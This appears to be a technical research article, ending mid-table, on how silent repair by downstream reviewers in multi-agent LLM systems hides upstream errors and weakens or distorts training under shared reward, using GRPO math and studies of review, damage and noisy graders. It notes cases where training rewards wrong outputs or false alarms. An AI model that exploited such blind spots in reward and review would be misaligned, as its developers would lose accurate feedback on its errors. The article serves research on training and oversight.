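# Silent Downstream Repair and the Loss of Corrective Feedback for Upstream Models

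## What silent repair is and which signals it removes

Many AI systems pass a model's output through another stage before anyone uses it. A second model reviews the text, a program reformats it, a filter blocks part of it, or a person edits it. Silent repair happens when this later stage fixes a mistake and nobody records the fix against the model that made it. The user gets a good answer, and the system logs a success. If developers then train the first model on these logs, its mistake may go uncorrected or even be rewarded.

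The *upstream model* produces output that is checked or worked on further before the system's result is scored. The *repairer* is whatever changes that output afterwards. A repair is *silent* when the correction is not recorded with the upstream output and never reaches the upstream model's training.

### One wrong answer, followed through the system

In an example system with two models, a solver reads a question and writes an answer, then a reviewer reads both and writes the final answer. A grading program compares the final answer with a reference answer and stores the question, the final answer and the score.

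The solver must find the total discount on a coat when a shop takes 20% off the price, then another 10% off the reduced price. The solver adds the two figures and writes 30%. The reviewer notices that the second discount applies to a smaller price (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72) and writes 28%, and the grader awards a 1.

The log now holds one row with the question, the answer "28%" and the score of 1, but not the solver's original "30%". The dashboard averages the scores, so it shows the same figure as if the solver had been right from the start. The trainer, the program that turns scores into changes in a model's parameters, still has the solver's text in memory because it needs that text to compute an update, but it receives a score of 1 for "30%".

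Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, call this situation filtered feedback, meaning that the reward is for the system's output and not the agent's own action. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) formalizes the same arrangement. Agents act in a fixed order, each reading what came before, and the joint reward is R(x, y_K), where x is the prompt and y_K is the last agent's output. The solver's answer y_1 affects the reward only by influencing what later agents produce. A *first-pass score*, by contrast, is a score for the upstream output before repair. It would be 0 for the coat question, but this system never computes it.

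### How a model learns from a score

A language model gives a probability to every text it could write. In policy-gradient training, the model writes an answer y to a prompt x, something scores the answer, and the trainer moves the parameters θ in proportion to

A · ∇θ log πθ(y | x).

The gradient is the direction that makes this answer more probable. The number A, the *advantage*, measures how much better the answer scored than a baseline, such as the average score on the same prompt. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The update contains no other information about the quality of "30%", so it leaves out the reviewer's reasoning about the smaller price.

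*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method that takes its baseline from a group of answers to the same question. The trainer samples G answers, collects their rewards, and gives every token of answer i the same value, A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation. Suppose the solver tries the coat question eight times and is right four times. Graded directly, the rewards are four 1s and four 0s, so right answers get +1 and wrong ones get −1. If the reviewer fixes three of the four wrong answers before grading, the rewards become seven 1s and one 0, with a mean of 0.875 and a standard deviation of about 0.33. The four right answers and the three repaired ones each get +0.38, while the unrepaired wrong answer gets −2.65. The update still makes wrong answers less likely overall, but by less than before. However, if the three repaired answers were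 all originally 30% and the unrepaired one was 32%, the update raises the probability that the solver answers 30%.

If the reviewer fixes all four, every reward is 1, every advantage is 0, and the solver learns nothing from the question. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this loss of signal in any group with identical rewards, and notes that loss curves and accuracy figures look stable while it happens. Such groups are common even without a reviewer. *EP-GRPO* (2026) found them in 58.77% of 16,882 training steps in a standard GRPO run on a mathematics dataset, with eight answers per question. A reliable reviewer increases that share by turning groups with mixed rewards into groups with identical ones.

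In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the trainer takes stored pairs of prompt and answer and raises the probability of each stored answer, word by word. Lambert notes that the model learns from the answers, since the trainer usually masks the prompt out of the loss calculation. Developers often get these answers from the system's own runs, by sampling many outputs and keeping the ones that scored well. *DeepSeekMath* observes that one such method reinforces all correct answers equally and does not penalise incorrect ones.

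What the solver learns this way depends on what the log contains. If the log contains only "28%", fine-tuning pushes the solver towards the right answer, which is useful, but nothing marks the example as a correction of what the solver tends to write. If the log contains the whole exchange, the result depends on which replies are used for training. Lambert describes two common choices for conversations with several turns, which are to train only on the final reply or on every assistant reply. If both models' turns are stored as assistant replies, the second choice makes "30%" a target to imitate, because the conversation ended well.

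### Why the solver gets the reviewer's score

The rule that gave the solver a 1 is *shared reward*, which gives every model that took part the same reward for the system's final result. It is current practice. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained organisations of one chief executive agent and up to eight specialists on one collective advantage, without estimating each agent's contribution. Over training, the share of runs containing a peer review rose from 40% to 67%, so opportunities for repair grew while agents still shared credit equally. *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (2025) trains a planner by giving every turn of a run the same reward, based on the final outcome. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), lists several more methods that give every agent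 the team's reward, and notes that one of them does not directly address free-riding.

These are reasonable ways to train a system. Zarov and colleagues' organisations improved from 46.3% to 51.8% on average across 16 held-out benchmarks. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that shared reward follows the *system gradient* on average, which is the direction of parameter change that most improves the final result of the whole system, including the repairer. In their analysis, the drawback of shared reward is noise, because each agent's update also reflects random variation in the other agents' performance. But a solver error that the reviewer always fixes doesn't reduce the system's accuracy, so the system gradient does not discourage it. Training therefore loses information about the solver on its own, which matters when someone runs the solver without the reviewer, switches to a weaker reviewer, or wants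 to pay for less reviewing.

### What can act as a repairer

The reviewer in the example is a second model. In *MarsRL*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a similar system, in which a Solver writes a solution, a Verifier looks for errors and a Corrector rewrites the solution. But the repairer need not be a model. It can be a parser that adds a missing bracket so that the next program can read the output, a tool that silently accepts a misspelled argument, or a safety filter that swaps a forbidden action for a permitted one. It can also be an engineer who fixes two lines of generated code before saving the file and has no reason to tell anyone.

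A model can also repair its own mistakes later in the same run. For example, a coding agent may issue a bad command, read the error message and try another. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that 71% of successful runs by command-line coding agents had recovered from at least one error. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), which covers agents that search and write up findings, annotators marked at least one error in 36.9% of successful runs. That figure includes runs in which the agent never fixed an unsupported step but still reached the right answer. Self-repair usually leaves the mistake in the transcript, but the signal is lost when the whole run receives a single score.

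### Unrecorded, unattributed, unused

People often speak of the missing signal as if it were one problem. There are three, and they call for different remedies.

An error goes *unrecorded* when the system overwrites it, as happens to "30%" in the coat example, and nobody can reconstruct it from the scores. Ben-Gal and Tong prove more generally that two systems can have identical agents and identical distributions of reward, even though one agent's output changes the expected reward in the first system and never affects it in the second. Data that pair each reward with what each agent did can distinguish the two systems, but the rewards alone can't.

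An error goes *unattributed* when the record contains it but nothing ties it to the model that made it. Suppose the engineers start storing a *trace*, a record of each step of the run, including who produced what and from which input. The trace contains both "30%" and "28%", but the score of 1 still applies to the run as a whole. Scoring by outcome skips *credit assignment*, the work of determining which model or step deserves the reward or the blame. *AgentLens* (2026) re-examined 1,136 software-engineering runs that had all passed their tests and so carried the same label. It judged 10.7% of them "Lucky Passes", weak processes that happened to produce a correct patch. A lucky pass is different from a repair, but a passing score hides both.

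Scoring each step does not automatically help either. In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) discuss a method for training process reward models, which score intermediate steps. The method finds the first error in a failed run and labels everything after it invalid, which in a multi-agent system penalizes a later agent for attempting a repair. It labels every step of a successful run valid, and a repaired run is successful, so "30%" would be labeled valid.

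Attribution is easy for the coat question because the grader can compare "30%" with the reference answer. It is much harder for a plan or a search query, which has no reference answer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives a small constructed example. The logged history is always the same, the reward is always 1, and a hidden condition decides which of two actions the model takes. This log is equally consistent with one action raising the expected reward by a half, compared with the alternative, and with that action lowering it by a half. No method using only the text, the action and the outcome can determine which is true. A system whose repairer never fails also produces logs in which the reward is always 1.

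An error goes *unused* when someone has identified it and attributed it to its source, but training does not use that information. A robotics benchmark, *LEAF* (2026), shows how easily this could happen. Its evaluator logs every error and separates clean successes from runs in which the robot's policy repaired an error within its first attempt, but its main metric adds the two together. That is sensible for judging whether a robot completes the task. However, a reward based on the same sum would treat clean and repaired runs equally, even though the log distinguishes them. An error also goes unused if the upstream model is not being trained at all. Zarov and colleagues report that the developers of Kimi K2.5 froze the weights of its subagents and trained only the orchestrator above them, because credit was ambiguous and training was unstable. Even a well-documented mistake by a subagent therefore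 does not change its weights.

*Surfacing* a repaired error means recording it and making it available to people or to training, so it has to get past all three obstacles. Liu and colleagues do this for their Solver by scoring its own solution against the reference answer, regardless of what the Corrector later does with it. They adopted separate rewards for each role after considering the reverse of the coat example, in which a Verifier wrongly flags a correct solution but the Corrector still ends on the right answer. Under a single final reward, the Verifier would earn credit for a false alarm.

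### Repair, propagation and the user

Error propagation is the opposite of silent repair, because the mistake passes downstream uncorrected and spoils the result. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) measured it across five benchmarks and five receiving models, varying the upstream message while holding the downstream task and evidence fixed. When the receiving model would have answered correctly without a message, a wrong message changed its answer in up to 32% of cases. In 94% of the audited harmful cases, the receiver had copied the specific wrong answer from the message. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) measures error propagation within a single agent's run using a "stickiness ratio", the probability of a wrong step after a wrong step divided by the probability of a wrong step after a correct one.

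If the reviewer had copied "30%", the customer would have had a wrong discount and the grader would have recorded a 0. That 0 might have counted against the reviewer as much as the solver, but the trainer would have had a failure to work with. Repair spares the user the effects of the error but can also remove the evidence that it occurred.

Few developers would give up repair to recover the evidence it removes. Liu and colleagues cite a pipeline by Huang and Yang in which Gemini 2.5 Pro checked and revised its own solutions, and solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The same model solved none in a single round. After Liu and colleagues trained their own system, the Solver alone scored 91.1% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and the full system scored 93.3%. Before that training, though, adding the other two roles had lowered the score from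 86.5% to 85.6%, so review does not always help.

Three rates determine the accuracy of the final results. The *upstream error rate*, p, is the share of upstream outputs that are wrong before any repair. The *repair rate*, r, is the probability that the final result is right when the upstream output was wrong. The *damage rate*, d, is the probability that the final result is wrong when the upstream output was right. A dashboard shows only their combined effect. With no damage, final accuracy is 96% both when the solver errs 40% of the time and a reviewer fixes 90% of its errors, and when the solver errs 10% of the time and the reviewer fixes 60%. Developers can tell these cases apart by grading a small random share of the solver's answers without repair, called a *bypass sample*. The proportion of wrong answers in the sample estimates p.

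## What reviewers do to the work they correct

Measuring the repair rate r and the damage rate d requires grading every answer before and after review, because the final score does not show how an answer came to be right or wrong. A correct final answer may have been correct from the start, or review may have repaired it. If the final answer is wrong, the reviewer may have missed the error, the upstream model may have ignored a correct objection, or a revision may have replaced one wrong answer with another or spoiled a correct one.

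### The same answers under three reviewers

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tested review and revision on 100 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad mathematics questions. The upstream model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, solved each problem once and got 52 right. A reviewer then read the problem and up to the last 2,000 characters of the solution, without the reference answer, and either accepted the solution or rejected it with a written critique. After a rejection, the upstream model revised its answer once using the critique. A program graded both versions by exact match.

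All the reviewers read the same 100 first answers. In one condition, Flash-Lite reviewed its own answers. In another, the reviewer was gpt-oss-20b, a mid-sized open-weight model from OpenAI. The weakest reviewer was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta that could solve almost none of the problems on its own.

Final accuracy was highest with gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer, at 64%, compared with 58% for self-review and 52% for Llama, which changed no final answer. Self-review caught the most errors, rejecting 85% of the wrong answers (its recall), against 56% for gpt-oss-20b and 4% for Llama. But it also rejected 18 of the 52 right answers, while gpt-oss-20b rejected one and Llama none.

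Tanveer classified every rejection by what came of it. Adding the accepted answers accounts for all 100 problems:

| First answer | What happened | Final answer | Self-review | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepted | Right | 34 | 51 | 52 |
| Right | Rejected, left unchanged | Right | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Right | Rejected, made wrong (damage) | Wrong | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Rejected, made right (repair) | Right | 9 | 12 | 0 |
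| Wrong | Rejected, left unchanged | Wrong | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong | Rejected, replaced by another wrong answer | Wrong | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| Wrong | Accepted | Wrong | 7 | 21 | 46 |

With 48 wrong first answers and 52 right ones, self-review has r = 9/48, or about 19%, and d = 3/52, or about 6%. For gpt-oss-20b, r = 12/48 = 25% and d = 0. For Llama, both are zero. Together with the upstream error rate p, here 0.48, they determine the final accuracy:

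final accuracy = (1 − p)(1 − d) + p · r.

For self-review this gives 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, and for gpt-oss-20b it gives 0.52 + 0.12 = 0.64, matching the measured results.

### Why self-review looked harmless

Self-review objected to 18 right answers. The upstream model changed three of them, all to wrong answers, and returned the other 15 unchanged. The number of spoiled answers therefore understates how often self-review objected by mistake.

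One of the three was a problem about counting circles, with the right answer 17. The reviewer cited the nine-point circle, a theorem about triangles, to argue that the count must be smaller, and the upstream model changed its answer to 7. If the model had given in to all 18 false objections and changed each right answer to a wrong one, d would have been 35%. Even with the nine repairs, accuracy would have been 43%, below the 52% it reached without review.

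A low damage rate can therefore reflect an upstream model that rarely acts on criticism rather than a good reviewer. If developers switch to an upstream model that follows criticism more readily, d could rise sharply under the same reviewer.

Tanveer presents the study as a pilot. It covers one upstream model, one benchmark, one round of revision and only problems with numerical answers. The gain from gpt-oss-20b is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0005), but the gain from self-review could be (p = 0.146), and the difference between the two gains could also be chance (p = 0.238). A provider's rate limit cut off 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, which were counted as acceptances, so its true recall may be higher. Llama's behaviour depended on the length of the prompt. Because each reviewer comes from a different model family, the design cannot separate the benefit of a more capable reviewer from that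 of one that makes different mistakes.

### Ignored objections and wrong revisions

A much larger experiment shows that ignoring the reviewer also has a downside. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of organising review on 4,181 Omni-MATH problems, with gpt-oss-120b in every role. One was a pipeline of planner, solver and reviewer. In the other, three peers discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it before submission.

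In the pipeline, 86% of the reviewer's warnings pointed to a real error, compared with 64% among the peers. But a useful critique changed the pipeline's next answer only 34% of the time, compared with 94% for the peers. When the first answer was wrong, the pipeline repaired it in 11.0% of cases and neglected the available critique in 48.8%, while the peers repaired it in 25.7% and neglected the critique in 26.2%. The remaining cases were failed attempts to fix the answer.

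The pipeline's resistance to critique did protect right answers, since it resisted 92% of false alarms and the peers only 71%. The two designs differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to how critique reaches the solver. When Yang and colleagues required the pipeline's solver to acknowledge each critique, neglect rose from 49% to 79%. The solver could acknowledge a critique without changing its answer, so an acknowledgement in a log is poor evidence that the answer was fixed.

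When a model changes its answer, the new one is often wrong as well. Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, measured this in 14 combinations of model, benchmark and method. The methods were debate, with three agents over five rounds, and self-correction, in which a model reviews its own answer once. The share of changed answers that were wrong ranged from 53% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 94% for a very small Llama model on school mathematics. On the same measure, Tanveer's counts give 74% for self-review (26 of 35 changes) and 50% for gpt-oss-20b (12 of 24).

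A system can become more accurate even when most of its revisions are wrong, because replacing one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy unchanged. Accuracy rises whenever the system corrects more answers than it spoils. In debates on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, 84% of GPT-4.1's changed answers were wrong, yet its accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. Nilayam and colleagues attribute such gains largely to majority voting in the first round. Even so, the share of wrong revisions alone does not establish their prediction that more agents or rounds cannot help while most revisions are wrong.

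Review can also lower accuracy. When GPT-4.1 corrected its own answers on GPQA Diamond, its accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.5%. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that under 2% of the answers the models changed had been right. About a third of GPT-4.1's changed answers ended up right, so if nearly all of them had started wrong, accuracy should have risen by several points. The study is useful evidence on how revisions turn out, but it does not give a reliable value of d, partly because it counts any change of answer as a detected error, including a change of format or a random difference between two attempts.

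Wrong revisions also make failures harder to trace. The log shows a failure, but it contains the revised answer rather than the upstream model's original one. This happened in 26 of the 42 failures in Tanveer's self-review condition. The original answer was wrong in a different way in 23 of those cases and right in the other three.

### What the upstream answer does to the reviewer

Testing how well a reviewer solves the problems alone would overestimate r, because reading a wrong draft can make the reviewer worse. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* reports that receiving models could answer correctly from their own evidence in 2,667 cases, but answered 297 of them (11.1%) incorrectly after seeing the upstream message. In those of the 297 cases where the upstream answer was wrong, the system missed a repair the receiver could have made.

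Letting the receiver answer before it saw the message did not restore its use of the evidence when the upstream answer was wrong. Labelling the message as unverified tool output made no clear difference either on the benchmark with enough cases to judge. In the reasoning that annotators examined, the receiver typically cited the right evidence and then adopted the wrong answer. Pointing to the actual location of the error helped most, but that requires someone to know where the error is.

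Hiding the draft is not a general solution, because it also hides good drafts. When the upstream answer was right, removing it lowered performance by 21 to 25 percentage points. For receivers with their own evidence, the help and harm from messages nearly cancelled out across all items, and the average effect of −0.6 points was indistinguishable from zero.

In a longer chain, the reviewer may never see the original mistake in a form it can check. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents that wrote reports from company filings. A researcher extracted figures, an analyst computed changes and ratios, a writer turned them into prose, and a reviewer checked the text for consistency. Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures after the first stage. The analyst turned a wrong cost figure into a growth rate, which the writer then turned into a sentence about supply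 chains. GPT-4o, judging without the source documents, flagged 72.0% of the errors right after the first stage but only 50.9% in the final reports.

They then varied where an automatic check took place. With no check, 60.7% of the errors survived to the final report, compared with 58.4% with one check at the end and 16.2% with a check at every handoff. The end check recovered so little partly because the experiment included no later agent to correct the numbers it flagged, so the result does not measure how well a final reviewer that can edit would do. The handoff checks compared figures with reference values that a working system would seldom have. The fall in detection along the chain is better evidence that late review is harder.

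In 87 of 266 interventions in the handoff checks, the wrong figure disappeared but the right one never reached the report. This outcome is neither repair nor damage, but scoring only for errors would count it as a success.

### How complete repair is

Estimates from other kinds of work vary widely. In *When Self-Verification Hurts*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) had models check and revise their own answers to questions about financial reports, and graded each required fact separately. They compared a generic check with their own method, which edits only when a repair is likely to help and limits what the model may change.

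A repairer has more to work with in software because it can run the code. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents on command-line tasks. It replayed each run up to the first complete solution and graded that solution as it stood before the agent checked and fixed it. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) gave seven models the error messages from their own faulty code. *OpenComputer* (2026) had a system repair the automatic checkers that grade computer tasks, with up to three attempts at each.

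| Repairer | Repair rate r | Damage rate d |
|---|---|---|
| Generic self-check, financial facts (Guo and colleagues) | 8.1% | 6.7% |
| Selective repair, financial facts (Guo and colleagues) | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Reviewer in a pipeline, olympiad mathematics (Yang and colleagues) | 11.0% | not given |
| Peer discussion, olympiad mathematics (Yang and colleagues) | 25.7% | not given |
| Self-review, olympiad mathematics (Tanveer) | 19% | 6% |
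| gpt-oss-20b as reviewer, olympiad mathematics (Tanveer) | 25% | 0% |
| Weakest command-line agent (Luo and colleagues) | at least about 17% | not given |
| Four strongest command-line agents (Luo and colleagues) | at least about 56–62% | not given |
| Logical errors in code, with error messages (*How Many Tries Does It Take?*) | about 45% | not given |
| Faulty automatic checkers (*OpenComputer*) | 89.4% | not given |

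The figures for command-line agents are rough lower bounds, calculated from accuracy before and after self-repair. GPT-5.5, for instance, rose from 49.2% to 78.7%. That gain of 29.4 points means it repaired at least roughly 58% of the 50.8% of answers it initially got wrong, and more if it also changed some correct answers to wrong ones.

Guo and colleagues calculate the net gain from review as p · r − (1 − p) · d, where p is the upstream error rate, r is the repair rate and d is the damage rate, so review improves accuracy only when p is greater than d / (r + d). With the rates in the table, the generic check helps only if more than 45% of the facts are missing or wrong, while the threshold for the selective method is about 13%. The same rule gives an upstream error threshold of 24% for Tanveer's self-review. A reviewer that helps a weak upstream model can therefore make a stronger model's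 output less accurate if r and d stay the same.

Repair rates above one half come from systems with outside evidence, such as a failed compilation or test. Even the newest coding agents depend on such evidence. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten of these agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the last, and graded every step with hidden tests. When nobody reported the failures, the agents eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the failed tests. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent, had repaired 30.1% by the next request without a report, but 60.0% after one message saying that verification had failed. When asked to judge finished code, agents were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

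A system's own count of successful repairs is a poor substitute for r. In *ActuBench* (2026), a pipeline that writes actuarial exam questions, about three-quarters of the flagged questions passed a second check after one repair, but passing doesn't prove that the questions were correct. Among Luo and colleagues' agents, only 51.5% of the solutions that passed the agent's own first checks were right.

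Reviewers achieve near-complete repair only in narrow settings. OpenComputer repaired 68 of 76 faulty checkers on simple calibration tasks, where a reference evaluation showed that something was wrong. Reviewers who only read and comment on difficult work leave most errors in place, so many upstream mistakes still end in a visible failure that training can use. Average repair rates can also hide large differences between kinds of error. The models in *How Many Tries Does It Take?* repaired syntax errors and wrong names far more reliably than faulty logic, so the mistakes that are easiest to fix are the most likely to vanish from the final score.

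## How repair weakens learning from the final result

The formula for final accuracy also shows how much a system gains when its solver makes fewer mistakes. Write S for the share of final results that are right:

S = (1 − p)(1 − d) + p · r.

Suppose training turns one wrong solver output into a right one. The wrong output would have led to a right final result with probability r, and the right one does so with probability 1 − d. The expected gain is the difference, 1 − d − r. Differentiating S gives the same answer:

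dS/dp = −(1 − d) + r = −(1 − d − r).

If a reviewer repairs a fraction r of the solver's wrong outputs and damages a fraction d of its right ones, cutting the solver's error rate by one percentage point raises final accuracy by only 1 − d − r points, compared with a full point without a reviewer. The expected reward for a right solver output is also 1 − d − r higher than for a wrong one, and this difference is the only learning signal for a trainer that sees just the final results.

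If d is zero and r approaches 1, the factor approaches zero, because nearly every final result is right regardless of the solver's accuracy. The factor is exactly zero whenever r = 1 − d, even in a system that often fails. For example, a reviewer that ignores the draft and solves the problem itself with 70% accuracy has r = 0.7 and d = 0.3, so the quality of the draft makes no difference. If r is larger than 1 − d, wrong drafts lead to right results more often than right drafts do, so training on the final result favours wrong drafts.

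Tanveer's reviewers were far from these limits, with a factor of about 0.75 for both self-review and gpt-oss-20b. The repair rates of the four strongest command-line agents that Luo and colleagues tested imply a factor of at most about 0.44.

The derivation assumes that r and d stay fixed as p changes and are the same for every mistake. Neither assumption holds exactly in real systems.

### A solver that errs 40% of the time

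Suppose a solver gets 40% of its answers wrong, and a reviewer repairs 95% of those and never makes a correct answer wrong. These rates are illustrative, and the figures for this example are calculated, not measured.

Of the solver's 1,000 answers, 600 are right from the start and the reviewer repairs 380 of the other 400, so final accuracy is 98%. All 980 earn a reward, so about 39% of the rewarded answers were wrong before repair. A right answer from the solver always earns 1, and a wrong one earns 0.95 on average.

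| | Grading the solver's answer | Grading the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the dashboard | 60% | 98% |
| Rewarded solver outputs that were wrong | 0% | 39% |
| Gap in expected reward, right minus wrong | 1 | 0.05 |
| GRPO groups of eight with mixed rewards | 98% | 15% |

The last row is calculated with a formula from *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) for the probability that a group provides no training signal. This happens when all G answers in the group get the same reward, which has probability S^G + (1 − S)^G if each answer earns a reward with probability S. For groups of eight, this is 1.7% when S is 0.6 and 85% when S is 0.98.

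The 98% in the first column is optimistic because it assumes the same error rate on every question, while real datasets contain many questions that a model nearly always or nearly never gets right. Bay and Yearick calculate that, even with no reviewer involved, 44% of groups of eight would have identical rewards on 215,608 problems from the Big-Math dataset.

Some trainers discard uniform groups and sample new ones until they have enough mixed groups, a technique from DAPO. In the example, the trainer would need on average 6.7 groups, or about 54 solver answers and as many reviews, to find one mixed group, compared with just over one group without the reviewer. Resampling keeps the training batches full, but it takes extra computation to make up for the missing signal.

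### What dividing by the spread restores

GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which might seem to undo the problem. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that this roughly triples the advantages in a group of eight with a single failure.

Bay and Yearick prove that when rewards are 0 or 1, GRPO's update is exactly the standard deviation of the group's rewards, σ, multiplied by the difference between two directions. The first is the average direction that makes rewarded answers more likely. The second, which is subtracted from the first, is the average direction that makes unrewarded answers more likely. Without GRPO's division by σ, the multiplier would be σ², which is much smaller when σ is small.

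*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that, in very large groups, the division makes GRPO maximise 2 · arcsin √S instead of S. The slope of this function is 1/√(S(1 − S)), which is 2.0 at 60% accuracy and 7.1 at 98%. In the example, the division therefore strengthens the solver's training signal from 5% to about 17% of what direct grading would give.

Most of this benefit disappears in groups of eight, because 85% of groups have identical rewards and so give the division no differences to enlarge. Averaged over all possible groups, the expected update is about 7% of the direct-grading value, compared with 5% without the division. By Bay and Yearick's approximation, a question with 98% success needs at least 64 answers to reach 90% of the large-group update, though they note that the approximation underestimates the number needed for such easy questions.

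The division also does not separate right answers from repaired ones, which make up 2.7 of every seven rewarded answers in the example. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO maximises a rescaled version of the probability of earning a reward. Rescaling changes the size of the updates, but training still optimises the system's success rather than the solver's. The division enlarges the random and useful parts of each group's update by the same factor.

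A small ablation without a reviewer suggests that the choice matters little in short runs. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a variant without the division ended within two percentage points of standard GRPO after 80 steps. Two runs of the same variant differed by about as much. The variant also changed how the loss depends on answer length, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the division.

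### Why shared reward still follows the system gradient

Shared reward gives the upstream model a signal that is weak but unbiased. The argument in Ben-Gal and Tong rests on a standard identity. The reward of a sampled output times the gradient of its log-probability equals, on average, the gradient of the expected reward. This holds whatever happens between the output and the reward, even if a reviewer is involved. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that for GRPO without the division, the expected update is (G − 1)/G times the gradient of the success rate.

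With a reviewer, that success rate is S. If r and d do not depend on the solver's parameters θ, the chain rule gives

∇θ S = −(1 − d − r) · ∇θ p.

In the example, this update points in exactly the direction that reduces the solver's errors, but it is one-twentieth as long. Its length accurately reflects the solver's value to the system, because with the reviewer in place, cutting the solver's error rate by ten percentage points would raise final accuracy by only half a point.

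The signal is also noisy. The variance of the reward is S(1 − S) = 0.0196. Only 3% of that comes from whether the solver was right, and the rest comes from chance in which errors the reviewer repairs.

Ben-Gal and Tong prove that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged, provided the baseline carries no information about the agent's own output. Credit-assignment methods that subtract such a baseline can reduce noise, but they cannot widen the gap of 0.05. A first-pass score can widen it, because it changes the goal from the system's success to the solver's own accuracy. Ben-Gal and Tong's training experiments do not settle how much noise reduction would help here, since they used systems in which several agents answer and a router picks one. In those experiments, less noisy signals brought no gain with three agents but a clear gain with nine.

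### Learning from a grader that accepts wrong answers

From the solver's side, a reviewer that repairs 70% of errors looks like a grader that wrongly accepts 70% of bad answers. A good answer that the reviewer spoils looks like one that the grader wrongly rejects. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) studies such graders and derives the same factor, one minus the false acceptance rate minus the false rejection rate. It also finds that GRPO's average advantage gap between good and bad answers is this factor divided by the reward's standard deviation.

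The researchers tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 Python problems, with groups of eight. A program checked each solution, and they then flipped its verdicts at random at chosen rates. The table gives average accuracy on separate problems over five runs, with the chosen error rates translated into r and d. Before this training, the model scored about 12.8%.

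| Wrong answers accepted (r) | Right answers rejected (d) | 1 − d − r | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The gains shrink as the factor falls, and performance collapses when the factor is negative. At the same factor of 0.3, accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones. Successful repairs cause the more harmful error, because they lead to the upstream model's wrong answers being accepted.

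Rad and colleagues argue that such noise affects the "rate, not fate" of learning. As long as the factor is positive, the model should reach the same accuracy, only later. They estimate that halving the factor roughly doubles the number of steps needed. The example solver, trained in groups of eight, would at first learn about 15 times more slowly than with direct grading, and the slowdown would approach 20 times as errors become rare. Their experiment stopped after 1,410 steps, so it supports the predicted slowdown better than the predicted recovery.

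The argument also assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to miss any error. Random flips satisfy this assumption, but reviewers fix some kinds of mistake far more reliably than others. Suppose the solver's 40% error rate consists of 36 percentage points of arithmetic errors, which the reviewer always fixes, and 4 points of misread questions, which it fixes half the time. The average repair rate is still 95%. Training can remove the misreadings, but every reward is then 1, so further training won't remove any remaining arithmetic errors.

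The slips could even become more common. In Rad and colleagues' model, GRPO tends to concentrate on whichever of several equally rewarded answers was most likely at the start. Suppose a solver initially answers "30%" to the coat question more often than the correct "28%", and the reviewer always fixes the error. Under their model, training will favour "30%" as long as some other answer still fails.

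Many training runs also penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and that a smaller factor leaves this balance closer to the original error rate. With such a penalty, weak feedback affects the final error rate as well as the speed of learning.

### A generator trained together with its evaluator

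*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test. In one of its systems, a generator answers a mathematics problem and an evaluator either accepts the answer or returns it with a critique. The generator gets up to three attempts, so it repairs its own work when the evaluator rejects an answer. Both roles receive the same reward for the final answer. The researchers trained them with GRPO, using separate trainable weights for each role, and graded first attempts separately for analysis.

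Their published counts for the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, are detailed enough to calculate r and d at four points in training, on 1,412 problems:

| Training step | First attempt right | r | d | 1 − d − r | Final answer right | Rewarded first attempts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 6% | 6% | 0.88 | 48% | 7% |
| 90 | 58% | 14% | 0.5% | 0.85 | 64% | 9% |
| 180 | 49% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.50 | 74% | 35% |
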